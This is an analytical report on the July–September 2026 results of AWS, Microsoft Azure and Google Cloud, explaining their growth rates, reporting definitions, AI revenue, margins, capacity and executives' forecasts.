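# AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud in the third quarter of 2026: growth, capacity, spending and market share

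## The three results and what each one measures

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the three largest businesses that rent out computing over the internet. Their parent companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, published results for July to September in late October 2026. AWS's growth accelerated sharply, with revenue up 39.3% from a year earlier, which Amazon (2026) described as its fastest growth in nearly five years. Both rivals still grew faster. Azure's revenue rose by almost half, and Google Cloud's slightly more than doubled.

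| Business | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39.3% |
| Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% |

AWS ranks ahead of Azure when growth is measured in dollars instead of percentages, because it started from a bigger base. Haranas (2026), in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*, puts the year-earlier revenues at $33 billion for AWS, $22.4 billion for Azure and $15.2 billion for Google Cloud. Over the year, Google Cloud added about $15.5 billion to its quarterly revenue, AWS about $13 billion and Azure about $10.8 billion. Market share depends on percentage growth, since a business that grows more slowly than its market loses share however many dollars it adds. The research firm Synergy Research Group estimates that AWS's share fell over the year from 29% to 26%.

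### What a cloud provider sells

A company that needs computers can buy servers, house them and hire people to run them, or it can rent from a cloud provider. The provider owns the data centres and the machines, and customers reach them over the internet and pay mostly for what they use. The oldest products are computing time, storage space and databases that the provider maintains. A retailer can rent extra servers for the holiday season and give them up in January, which it could not do with servers it owned. The industry calls the largest cloud providers hyperscalers.

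AI brought two new kinds of demand, training and inference. Training a model means running one calculation across thousands of accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need), often for weeks. Few customers train models at the largest scale, but each of them wants a lot of capacity at once and will sign a contract years ahead to get it. Far more customers use inference, which means running a finished model. Providers usually charge for inference by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, so the bill grows with the amount that a model reads and writes. An AI agent working on a long task can use many more tokens than a chatbot answering a question.

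Much of what the providers sell in this line is access to other companies' models. Amazon's inference service, Bedrock, offers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, among others. Amazon also lists OpenAI among the customers that signed new AWS agreements since the previous results, so a company can be both a supplier to a cloud provider and its customer. Microsoft's nearest equivalent to Bedrock is Foundry, a platform for building AI applications and agents. Foundry had more than 120,000 customers, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) from Microsoft's call with investors on 28 October.

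The business now also needs a different mix of assets. On that call Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said roughly three-quarters of the quarter's investment went to short-lived assets, mainly general-purpose and AI processors. A data centre building can last for decades, but chips wear out or become outdated within several years, and the provider has to earn back their cost in that time.

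### The financial measures

Year-over-year growth compares a quarter with the same quarter of the previous year. Azure's revenue rose from $22.4 billion to $33.2 billion, a gain of $10.8 billion, or 48% of the earlier figure. Comparing the same months removes seasonal swings, but the measure responds slowly because each figure includes the growth of four successive quarters. Between the June and September quarters alone, Azure grew by about 13%.

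Changes in exchange rates over the year can distort the comparison for companies that sell abroad, so companies also report some growth rates in "constant currency", which excludes those changes. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release shows that revenue at Microsoft Cloud, which includes more than Azure, grew 30% as reported and 31% in constant currency. Azure's growth was the same on both measures.

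An annualized run rate is one quarter's revenue multiplied by four, so AWS's $46.0 billion gives $184 billion. The run rate is useful for conveying size, but it is not a forecast, and it is higher than the past year's revenue if revenue has been rising. The gap can be large. Azure's run rate is about $133 billion, while its revenue over the four quarters to September 2026 was about $113 billion, with the earlier quarters' figures taken from Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026), a September filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

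Backlog is the value of what customers have contracted for but the company has not yet delivered. Microsoft publishes a broad version called "commercial remaining performance obligation", which also includes money that customers have paid in advance. It stood at $677 billion at the end of September. Hood expected roughly 30% of it, or about $203 billion, to become revenue within twelve months. The total covers all of Microsoft's commercial contracts, including those for office software, so it does not measure Azure's backlog alone.

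Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years, such as data centres, servers and chips. Companies differ over whether leased assets count. Microsoft's $45.2 billion for the quarter includes $7.4 billion of finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft counts the full principal value of each finance lease on the day it begins. Without these leases, its capex was $37.8 billion. Its cash payments for property and equipment were slightly higher than that, at $39.4 billion, because companies do not always record and pay for equipment in the same quarter.

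Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus the cash it pays for property and equipment. For Microsoft that was $58.0 billion minus $39.4 billion, or $18.6 billion. The calculation leaves out finance leases, so if two companies have the same total capex, the one that leases more will show higher free cash flow, at least at first. Amazon's headline figure, an outflow of $42.4 billion, covers the latest twelve months, so it is not comparable with Microsoft's three-month figure. Both figures also cover the whole company, including Amazon's shops and warehouses and Microsoft's Windows and Xbox businesses.

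### What each reported unit contains

The AWS result is the simplest to define. AWS is one of Amazon's three reporting segments, the divisions for which a company publishes separate revenue and profit. The other two cover Amazon's remaining North American and international businesses, which are largely retail. The AWS segment covers worldwide sales of computing, storage, databases and related services, including Bedrock. In the third quarter, it produced 23% of Amazon's net sales and 63% of its operating income ($17.8 billion of $28.1 billion).

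Azure is a product line within Microsoft's "Agents and Infra" segment, which had revenue of $76.8 billion in the quarter. Azure made up about 43% of that. The rest came from Microsoft 365 (the subscription version of Office), server software that customers run on their own machines, business applications, and consulting and support. Microsoft defines Azure revenue as revenue from "cloud and AI consumption-based services and virtual desktop offerings". "Consumption-based" means that customers pay according to how much they use. A virtual desktop is a PC that runs in a data centre and appears on the user's screen.

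*Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft adopted this narrower definition when it began to publish Azure's revenue each quarter. Microsoft moved the cloud version of GitHub, where programmers store and share code, to the Microsoft 365 line, along with other developer services and Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff. It moved cloud products for healthcare and life sciences to a new line for industry software. Microsoft also recalculated earlier quarters, so the 48% growth rate uses the same definition for both periods. The change made little difference to Azure's growth for the June quarter, which was 43% on the old definition and 42% on the new one.

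The more serious gap is in profit. Microsoft reports profit margins for Microsoft Cloud and for its segments, but not for Azure alone, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* (2026). Some comparisons of the three providers list $40.6 billion of operating income next to Azure. That figure covers all of Agents and Infra and is larger than Azure's revenue.

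Google Cloud, like AWS, is a segment with a published profit, which rose to $11.1 billion for the quarter from $3.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google Cloud Platform, the part that resembles AWS and Azure, sells infrastructure, data tools, cybersecurity and AI services such as Gemini Enterprise. The segment is more mixed than AWS because it also includes organizations' subscriptions to Google Workspace, the paid version of Gmail, Docs and Google's other office programs.

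Since 2026 Google Cloud has also earned revenue by selling TPU systems. The TPU, or tensor processing unit, is Google's own accelerator. Customers have long rented time on TPUs in Google's data centres, and some now buy the equipment. Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, says a TPU system combines hardware, system software, compilers (the programs that translate a developer's code into instructions for the chip), storage and networking. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to the quarter's growth. Selling these systems is closer to a computer manufacturer's business than to cloud services. The $30.7 billion in revenue and the 103% growth cover the platform, the office software and the systems together.

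The three results differ most clearly in how they treat office software. Google includes Workspace in Google Cloud, while Microsoft keeps Microsoft 365 outside Azure. Microsoft also shifts the same pool of data-centre machines between Azure customers and its own products, so where it books the revenue depends on how the machines are used. Revenue from a customer renting an accelerator chip to run a model counts towards Azure, but if the same chip is used to run Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word and Excel, the revenue counts towards Microsoft 365.

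"Microsoft Cloud", which is easily confused with Azure, combines Azure with the commercial cloud version of Microsoft 365 and the cloud part of Microsoft's industry software. It had revenue of $63.9 billion in the quarter. If that figure replaced Azure's in the table, Microsoft would be the largest of the three providers but also the slowest-growing, because Microsoft Cloud grew 30%, nine points less than AWS. Azure is a closer match for AWS, which mainly sells infrastructure, because nearly half of Microsoft Cloud is business software. Azure grew about nine points faster than AWS, a gap far larger than the one-point effect of Microsoft's change of definition in June. The comparison with Google Cloud is looser, because two of Google Cloud's components have no counterpart in Azure as Microsoft now defines it.

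### Fiscal calendars

The three results cover the same three months, 1 July to 30 September 2026, so the quarterly figures need no adjustment for dates. Amazon and Alphabet follow the calendar year and call this the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft calls it the first quarter of fiscal 2027, because its fiscal year began on 1 July 2026, as Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Major Overhaul of its Financial Reporting* notes.

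Microsoft's annual figures cover a different period from Amazon's and Alphabet's, which follow the calendar year. Azure's $101.9 billion of revenue for fiscal 2026 covers July 2025 to June 2026, so half of that period falls outside calendar 2026. Microsoft's quarters are also numbered differently, which makes it easy to pick the wrong one. Microsoft's third quarter of fiscal 2026 is January to March, when Azure's revenue was $26.0 billion. That is about $7 billion less than in July to September 2026, the quarter comparable to the one in which AWS's revenue was $46.0 billion.

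## AWS: how growth rose from 20% to 39% in a year

AWS's revenue was growing at about 17% a year in the first half of 2025. Growth reached 20.2% in the September quarter, and Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in that quarter's earnings release that AWS had not grown that fast since 2022. The rate has risen every quarter since September 2025.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Growth from the previous quarter | Operating income | Operating margin |
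|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $33.0 billion | 20.2% | 6.9% | $11.4 billion | 34.6% |
| October–December 2025 | $35.6 billion | 24% | 7.8% | $12.5 billion | 35.0% |
| January–March 2026 | $37.6 billion | 28% | 5.6% | $14.2 billion | 37.7% |
| April–June 2026 | $42.2 billion | 36.7% | 12.4% | $16.6 billion | 39.4% |
| July–September 2026 | $46.0 billion | 39.3% | 8.9% | $17.8 billion | 38.7% |

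Amazon's (2026) release for the June quarter also gives AWS's growth without currency effects. Through that quarter, the adjusted rates round to the same percentages as the reported ones, so exchange rates don't explain the acceleration.

The latest of the four increases in AWS's year-over-year growth rate was the smallest. The rate rose by more than eight percentage points between the March and June quarters of 2026, then by less than three between June and September. A year-over-year rate rises whenever revenue grows faster from one quarter to the next than it did a year earlier. AWS's revenue grew 12.4% from the March quarter to the June quarter, against 5.5% a year earlier, and 8.9% from the June quarter to the September quarter, against 6.9% a year earlier.

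On the October earnings call, Jassy said AWS faced a difficult comparison because it had added a lot of capacity in the same quarter of 2025 (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a machine-assisted Chinese translation of the call). The harder comparison accounts for the smaller part of the slowdown. If AWS had repeated its 12.4% quarterly growth, its year-over-year growth would have reached about 44%.

AWS's quarterly revenue rose by $4.6 billion in the June quarter, 80% more than its previous largest increase, according to CBINEWS's *亚马逊Q2财报* (2026), a Chinese account of the July earnings call. It rose by about $3.7 billion in the September quarter, its second-largest increase to date.

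### Operating margin

AWS's operating income rose 56% over the year, from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion, while revenue rose 39%. Its operating margin rose from 34.6% to 38.7% because costs grew by about 31%, more slowly than revenue.

Part of that gain may come from a weak starting point. Amazon took a company-wide severance charge of $1.8 billion in the September quarter of 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Every $330 million of the charge that fell on AWS lowered its margin that quarter by one percentage point. AWS had earned a margin of 39.5% in the first quarter of 2025, so the latest figure is a recovery rather than a new high.

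Jassy gave several reasons for the margin. The ordinary cloud business, which Amazon calls "core", has earned high margins for years, which he credits to two decades of experience in running it leanly. Margins on AI services are "rapidly improving", according to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), and Jassy said they were well ahead of where core margins stood at a similar age. In July he had described the AI business as only slightly ahead. He gave no percentage either time.

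Jassy's other argument is about who owns the equipment. AWS owns most of its capacity or leases it for long periods, and it runs much of its work on chips it designed. Some cloud providers rent from "neoclouds", younger companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Jassy said this gives a provider an operating margin about 35 percentage points lower than leasing data centres long term. That might explain why AWS earns more than a rival that rents, but it explains less of a rise over twelve months, because AWS already owned data centres and designed chips a year ago.

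AWS's operating margin fell by 0.7 percentage points between the June and September quarters. AWS turned about a third of its additional revenue into operating income, a smaller share than it earns on its revenue as a whole. Jassy said the price of memory and other components, along with depreciation on new equipment, was reducing AI margins. Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over its years of use, so it keeps rising for some time after the spending that caused it.

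### How much of the growth came from AI

In July Amazon said that AWS's AI business had passed an annualized run rate of $25 billion and was growing at triple-digit percentages. Jassy repeated the figure in October on a podcast with the investment firm a16z. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese-language account of the conversation, *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026), he said that three years into the current wave of AI, this business was about 400 times as large as all of AWS had been three years after its launch, when its run rate was about $60 million.

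The July figures suggest that AWS's revenue from everything other than AI grew by roughly 17% to 30% in the year to the June quarter. If AI's annual run rate was close to $25 billion, AI brought in about $6.3 billion that quarter, or 15% of AWS's revenue. Triple-digit growth means that AI revenue had at least doubled, so it accounted for between $3.1 billion and $6.3 billion of the $11.4 billion increase in AWS's quarterly revenue.

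The true figure was above the bottom of that range, which assumes that AWS had no AI revenue in mid-2025. It must have had some, because its AI business had a measurable growth rate. A year earlier, AWS as a whole had been growing at about 17%, including its faster-growing AI business, so ordinary cloud services very probably sped up too. Jassy said the same of the September quarter, reporting that revenue from core computing and from storage each grew at its fastest rate in years, but he gave no figures.

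Inference made up "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue in the September quarter, and Jassy said the share was rising. Training still brings in a large amount.

### Bedrock

Customers use Bedrock, Amazon's inference service, from within their existing AWS accounts. Amazon reports that Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens in the September quarter as a year earlier, and Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on it. On the call, Jassy described it as the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service AWS has had.

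Spending on Bedrock had already risen 170% in the March quarter from the previous quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In the June quarter, customers spent more on Bedrock than in all earlier quarters combined. Together, these figures imply that spending in the June quarter was more than 3.7 times that of the last quarter of 2025. By then Bedrock had hundreds of thousands of customers, and it had gained more of them in six months than in its first two years.

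Calculating how much of AWS's growth came from Bedrock would require Bedrock's revenue in dollars, not just these multiples. Dividing one multiple by the other does not give a change in price either, because the token figure covers all customers and the sevenfold figure covers only large American companies. Still, it would not be surprising if revenue grew more slowly than tokens, since the cost of inference has been falling. Jassy wants it to fall much further and told the a16z podcast that inference is still about ten times too expensive.

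Part of Bedrock's growth comes from a wider choice of models. AWS added OpenAI's models to the service in 2026, and Jassy said their use was growing quickly. AWS has since added web search for them and a preview of Bedrock Managed Agents, an OpenAI-powered service for building AI agents. Tens of thousands of customers also use AgentCore, a set of tools for building agents and running them securely. In the September quarter, they deployed twice as many agents as in the previous three quarters combined.

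Jassy thinks Bedrock could eventually become as large as EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud), the service through which AWS rents out virtual servers. He also compared the two on the call a year earlier. His prediction depends on no single model winning the market. He expects that within two or three years six to eight models will each be able to handle at least 95% of customers' work, though they will differ in cost, speed and particular skills. A company that uses several models has a reason to get them all through one supplier. If one or two developers stayed clearly ahead, customers would have less need for an intermediary because they could buy directly from those developers.

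Security is the other selling point. AWS does not share customers' inputs and outputs with the companies that made the models, and it creates a private copy of any model a customer adapts to its own data. This matters most to large companies with confidential records, which may be why Amazon highlights Fortune 500 spending.

### The claim that AI raises other cloud spending

Jassy describes AWS's growth as a "flywheel", a cycle in which each kind of business brings in more of the next. A company moves its applications and data to AWS. When it adds AI to those applications, it prefers to run the model close to the data, so it buys inference from AWS too. The AI work also needs ordinary computing, storage and networking. Amazon puts some of the revenue back into AWS's services, which attracts more companies.

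AI also increases demand for ordinary computing, because much of the work around a model doesn't run on accelerators. When an AI agent fixes a fault in a program, the model writes the new code on an accelerator, but the agent then has to open files, query databases and run tests, which uses CPUs, the general-purpose processors in any server. Developers create similar demand when they train a model further after its initial training, a stage known as post-training. In one method, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks many times and is rewarded for successful attempts, and checking the attempts also uses CPUs.

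As evidence, Amazon reports that core revenue accelerated alongside AI revenue. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported the same pattern in July. Amazon also says that customers' commitments to spend on Graviton, its own CPU, grew more than twentyfold in the year to September. The order backlog for the previous generation of Graviton doubled in three months, even though AWS had released a newer generation.

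The Graviton figures support the claim best, because ordinary growth in websites and business software would be unlikely to produce a twentyfold rise in a year. But they are commitments to future spending, and a few large contracts can change them substantially. Core revenue may also be accelerating because companies are still moving older systems to the cloud. Jassy estimates that about 85% of the world's IT spending still goes on systems that companies run on their own premises, and says AWS is now winning mainframes and storage networks that the industry once thought would never move. AI tools help with those moves, which makes the two causes harder to separate. None of this evidence shows how much spending on ordinary computing accompanies each dollar spent on AI.

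If AI developers are renting CPUs to train their models, a fall in AI demand would reduce some of what Amazon counts as core revenue, as well as its AI revenue.

On the a16z podcast, Jassy compared demand for AI to a barbell. At one end, AI laboratories use enormous amounts of computing, and at the other, companies use AI to save money, for instance by automating customer service. The middle is the software that companies run every day, most of which does not yet use inference. Jassy expects nearly all of it to do so within five to seven years, but companies will rewrite their programs for AI chips only if the cost comes down.

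### Trainium and Graviton

Amazon designs its own chips largely to lower that cost. It bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015, and Jassy calls this perhaps the most successful acquisition in the company's history. Amazon's Trainium chips train and run AI models, while its Graviton chips handle general computing. Jassy says Trainium delivers 30–40% more performance for the money, and makes a similar claim for Graviton. Amazon estimates that its chips saved customers more than $2 billion in the September quarter.

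Amazon put the combined revenue run rate of Trainium and Graviton at more than $10 billion in its results for the last quarter of 2025. Three months later Amazon (2026) gave more than $20 billion for its chips business, but that figure also included Nitro, which handles networking, storage and security inside AWS's servers. The two figures therefore do not show that the business doubled in a quarter. By the end of June the chips business had passed $25 billion.

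Customers have so far paid for Trainium and Graviton by using AWS machines that contain them, so AWS's total already includes this revenue. It also overlaps with AI revenue, because a customer who trains a model on Trainium adds to both figures. Adding the $25 billion for chips to the $25 billion for AI would count some sales twice.

Graviton is well established, and 98% of EC2's thousand largest customers use it. Trainium depends much more on a few very large buyers, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, whose commitments run for years. In October Jassy said commitments to Trainium, like those to Graviton, had grown more than twentyfold in a year. AWS was also charging more for short-term use of older Trainium chips than in the first half of 2026, although older computing equipment normally gets cheaper. The price rise is good for revenue, but it suggests some of AWS's growth comes from a shortage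 that new supply could end. Jassy argued on the call that AWS's long-term economics do not depend on scarcity.

Software can be an obstacle to wider use of Trainium. Most AI developers use a toolkit called PyTorch, and moving their programs to an unfamiliar chip can mean rewriting code. Amazon recently released TorchNeuron, open-source software that it says lets existing PyTorch programs run on Trainium without changes.

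By October Amazon planned to offer Trainium outside AWS from the end of 2027, a decision Jassy attributed to requests from customers. In July he had said only that this was very likely to happen at some point. Amazon would be following Google, which has begun selling TPU systems. While AWS is short of capacity, though, selling a chip means giving up years of rental revenue from it. The plan can hardly affect AWS's growth in 2027, but it might in 2028 if Amazon counts the sales as AWS revenue.

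### The forecast for 2027 and 2028

Jassy expects AWS's revenue to grow by more than 40% in 2027 and again in 2028, an unusually long-range forecast for Amazon. He also believes AWS can reach more than $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years.

To meet the forecast, AWS mainly has to keep up its latest pace. Its revenue grew 8.9% between the June and September quarters, which compounds to about 40% over a year. If AWS held that quarterly rate, its revenue would be about $249 billion in 2027, a little over 41% more than in 2026, and about $350 billion in 2028. That would be difficult because the same percentage means a larger dollar increase each quarter. AWS would have to add about $4 billion to its quarterly revenue in the last quarter of 2026 and about $8 billion in the last quarter of 2028.

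AWS's next two results will probably look good, because its year-over-year growth rate will rise again if quarterly growth exceeds just 7.8% and then 5.6%. That will be harder in the June quarter of 2027, when quarterly growth will have to exceed the 12.4% of a year earlier.

Amazon is confident mainly because customers have already bought much of the capacity. Jassy told the a16z podcast that, apart from a portion kept for pay-as-you-go customers, AWS had sold all of its capacity for 2026, most of it for 2027 and a large part of it for 2028. AWS also expects to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027. If revenue grows by 8.9% a quarter, it would reach about $70 billion in the last quarter of 2027, almost exactly twice the figure for the last quarter of 2025. The 2027 forecast is consistent with the building plan if AWS opens its data centres on time and earns as much from each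 unit of power as it did before.

Prices are a bigger uncertainty for 2028 and beyond. If the cost of inference falls tenfold, as Jassy hopes, and AWS passes the saving on, revenue from inference will grow only if customers use more than ten times as much. The trillion-dollar goal also allows for a wide range of growth rates. Starting from $350 billion in 2028, AWS would need to grow about 42% a year to reach $1 trillion in 2031, but only about 14% a year to reach it in 2036.

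Amazon's shares fell about 7% in after-hours trading despite the forecast. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) attributed the fall to worries about the rest of the business and about how much cash Amazon was spending on AI. *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* (Bishop, 2026) reported that earnings of $1.89 a share had missed analysts' estimates. AWS's revenue, however, was 1.3% above what analysts expected. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the market disbelieved Jassy's growth figures. In July, when AWS's growth had jumped to 37% and Amazon had raised its spending plan by $20 billion, the shares rose about 9% after hours.

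## Microsoft Azure: 48% growth and the first revenue figure in dollars

Azure's growth rate barely changed for most of the past year and then jumped. The revenues below come from Microsoft's September filing, except the latest, which comes from 凤凰网's Chinese news report *微软首次公布Azure云收入331.65亿美元 第一财季净利润同比增长32%* (2026).

| Quarter | Azure revenue | Growth from a year earlier | In constant currency | Growth from the previous quarter |
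|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $22.4 billion | 40% | 39% | 8.1% |
| October–December 2025 | $24.1 billion | 39% | 38% | 7.8% |
| January–March 2026 | $26.0 billion | 40% | 39% | 7.8% |
| April–June 2026 | $29.4 billion | 42% | 42% | 13.1% |
| July–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | 48% | 48% | 12.7% |

Azure's growth rose by six percentage points in the latest quarter. Some press accounts report a rise of five points because they use the June figure of 43%, which is based on Microsoft's old definition of Azure.

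Azure's September quarter was more unusual than its June quarter. Azure had also grown quickly in the June quarter of 2025, by 11.7% from the previous quarter, but its growth then slowed to 8.1% in the September quarter. In 2026 its growth hardly slowed between those two quarters, while AWS's fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Each business added about $3.7 billion of quarterly revenue between June and September, although AWS was more than 40% larger in the June quarter.

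In July Microsoft forecast growth of about 45% in constant currency, and in September it adjusted this to 44–45% to fit the new definition. Analysts expected 44.8%, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a Chinese account of the results. Azure's revenue was $0.7–0.9 billion higher than the adjusted forecast implied.

### The first figures in dollars

Amazon has published AWS's revenue since 2015. Microsoft used to publish Azure's growth rate each quarter and, more recently, rough annual totals of $75 billion for fiscal 2025 and more than $100 billion for fiscal 2026. Those totals were too rough for calculating growth. 华尔街见闻 compared them in September and got about 33%, while Microsoft's own figure for the year was 41%. Under the new definition, Azure's exact revenue was $72.6 billion in fiscal 2025 and $101.9 billion in fiscal 2026, an increase of 40%.

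The closest quarterly figure was for "server products and cloud services", which also included software that customers run on their own servers. It came to $37.1 billion in the June quarter, about 25% more than Azure as Microsoft now defines it. Anyone comparing Azure with AWS had to estimate how much of this to subtract.

On 2 September 2026, Microsoft published Azure's revenue for each of the previous eight quarters, which outsiders had until then had to estimate. With those figures, The Star's *Microsoft reveals Azure cloud sales in reporting shift* (2026) could place Azure between AWS and Google Cloud in size. The October figure was the first to appear with a quarter's results, although *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) described it as the first overall.

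Two years of revenue figures in dollars show how fast Azure has been catching up with AWS. Azure's revenue was about 58% of AWS's in the September quarter of 2024, 68% a year later and 72% in 2026. It gained about nine percentage points in the first year and only four in the second, because AWS's growth had picked up. In dollars, AWS's quarterly lead widened over the latest year, from $10.6 billion to $12.8 billion.

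Investors had long wanted these numbers. In 2015 Steve Ballmer, a former Microsoft chief executive who was then a large shareholder, publicly asked for better disclosure of the cloud business. Jonathan Neilson, the company's head of investor relations, said Azure had now reached a size at which more transparency felt right. The European Commission was also deciding whether to regulate AWS and Azure as "gatekeepers" under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Constantin notes that the lack of a revenue figure had made the Commission's case harder to establish. It adds that Microsoft has not linked the disclosure to the Commission's decision, and that changes to segments take many months to prepare.

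Azure's growth is still hard to compare over longer periods, because the restated revenues go back only to July 2024 and older growth rates are not consistent with the current ones. Microsoft had also narrowed the definition of Azure before, when it removed the data-analysis tool Power BI and a group of products for managing employees' devices and accounts, as TechRadar's *Microsoft is changing how it reports some results* describes. Both changes brought Azure closer to a pure pay-by-use business.

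### From three segments to two

Until June 2026, Azure was part of Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud segment, along with server software and support services. A second segment, Productivity and Business Processes, held Office, LinkedIn and business applications, and a third, More Personal Computing, held Windows, Xbox and search advertising. Microsoft has merged Intelligent Cloud with nearly all of Productivity and Business Processes to form Agents and Infra. LinkedIn's advertising and premium subscriptions, worth about $9.7 billion a year, went instead to the other new segment, Devices and Consumer.

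| Part of Agents and Infra | Revenue, fiscal 2026 | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | $101.9 billion | Computing and AI services that customers pay for by use |
| Microsoft 365 cloud | $100.3 billion | Office subscriptions, Copilot, GitHub, security tools |
| Productivity and server licensing | $37.3 billion | Software for customers' own machines |
| Industry solutions | $20.3 billion | Business applications, LinkedIn's recruiting and sales tools, healthcare software |
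| Frontier and support services | $8.3 billion | Consulting and support |

Azure became the largest of these lines only in the first three months of 2026, when it overtook Microsoft 365 cloud.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, justifies the merger by saying that AI is blurring the boundaries between the company's products. An agent that a customer builds in Foundry may use a database in Azure and documents in Microsoft 365, and all three run on the same pool of machines. Any separate profit figure for Azure would depend heavily on how Microsoft divided the cost of that pool.

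But investors also lost a fair guide to Azure's profitability. Microsoft no longer reports costs and margins for the old segments, according to Techzine's *Microsoft will start disclosing Azure revenue*. Azure accounted for roughly three-quarters of revenue in one of them, Intelligent Cloud, which earned a margin of about 41% in the June quarter. Productivity and Business Processes earned about 58%. The new segment's operating income was about $40.6 billion, based on the 24% growth that Hood reported and a restated $32.7 billion a year earlier. That is 53% of the segment's revenue, but Office raises this margin a great deal.

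At a margin of 41%, Azure would have earned about $13.5 billion in the September quarter, a third of the $40.6 billion. AWS earned $17.8 billion. The estimate for Azure may be too high, since the server software that shared its old segment costs little to supply once Microsoft has written it. Microsoft Cloud's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, fell to 66%. Hood attributed the fall to Azure's growing share of sales, which means that Azure's gross margin, though it had improved, is below the Microsoft Cloud average. This is another hint that the estimate is too high.

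### What lifted growth above the forecast

Hood credited the better result to extra capacity and higher prices. Microsoft's engineers got more work out of its GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI computing, and the company assigned the freed capacity to Foundry. The engineers also found underused CPUs that Microsoft could rent out. Foundry's customers paid more per token than Microsoft had expected. 格隆汇 lists storage among the efficiency gains, but in the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* Hood mentions storage only as something AI work requires, along with GPUs, CPUs and memory.

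Microsoft has more demand than it can serve, so when its engineers make software run more efficiently, it can sell the capacity they free up. A cloud provider with idle machines would only reduce its costs. Suppose 300 GPUs run one of Microsoft's own products, and engineers get 50% more work out of each. The same work now needs 200 GPUs, and the company can offer the other 100 to Azure customers without buying or installing anything. This adds revenue within the quarter at little extra cost.

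How much capacity this frees depends on whether the product's own use is growing. Microsoft said it had raised the throughput of its Copilot workloads by more than 50% in the quarter, but Copilot's daily users also rose by nearly 50%. If each user's demands stayed the same, Copilot needed about as many machines at the end of the quarter as at the start. The higher throughput still left Azure with more capacity to sell, because without it Copilot would have taken more machines from Azure.

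With CPUs, the saving comes instead from finding spare capacity that can be sold. Providers divide a physical server into several virtual ones, and some of its capacity can sit idle even when the provider has no whole servers left to rent. Microsoft didn't say how much spare capacity it found, but Hood said it had been able to turn the gains into revenue quickly.

Installing new equipment faster also helps. In its biggest regions, Microsoft cut the time between delivery and first use by about 20% in one quarter for Nvidia GB300 systems, which make up most of its new GPUs. If that time fell from 50 days to 40, for example, each new system would start earning revenue ten days sooner, but a further gain would require another cut.

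Efficiency gains had already helped in the June quarter. According to *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, Statementdog's Chinese summary of the July call, Hood said that Microsoft could turn such gains into revenue immediately and that they had pushed Azure's growth above expectations. The summary also reports that Foundry's revenue had doubled and that it had 100,000 customers. By October, revenue had more than tripled from a year earlier, while the number of customers had risen by only about a fifth since July. Most of Foundry's acceleration therefore probably came from existing customers spending more.

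Part of that spending reflects the price of tokens. Revenue per token can rise even if list prices don't change, because customers may switch to more expensive models. Hood said high-quality models had helped revenue and earned good margins, and Nadella said demand for OpenAI's latest models had been strong. Revenue per token could also fall, because Nadella expects customers to move work back and forth between the best models and cheaper ones. Revenue from open-source models on Foundry grew tenfold in a year, and Microsoft is developing its own models to provide similar results at lower cost. Both kinds of model could lower average revenue per token even if customers use Foundry more.

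Efficiency and prices better explain why Azure beat Microsoft's forecast than why it grew 48%. Microsoft had already forecast about $10 billion of the $10.8 billion that Azure added to its quarterly revenue over the year. The unexpected gains must have been worth somewhat more than the $0.7–0.9 billion by which Azure beat the forecast, since they also made up for capacity that outside suppliers delivered late. Nadella said the growth was broad-based, across large and small businesses and across ordinary cloud services as well as AI. But a single customer, OpenAI, brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

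### The forecast for the December quarter

Microsoft expects Azure to grow by 49–50% in constant currency in the December quarter, and it expects exchange rates to have no meaningful effect on its total revenue growth. Some press reports gave only the top of the range. The forecast implies Azure revenue of $36.0–36.2 billion.

Under Microsoft's forecast, Azure's quarterly growth would slow from 12.7% in the September quarter to 8–9% in the December quarter. Its annual growth rate would rise only because quarterly growth was even lower in the December quarter of 2025, at 7.8%. AWS grew 8.9% in its latest quarter, so if Microsoft's forecast is accurate and AWS keeps up its pace, Azure will gain little on AWS in the last three months of 2026.

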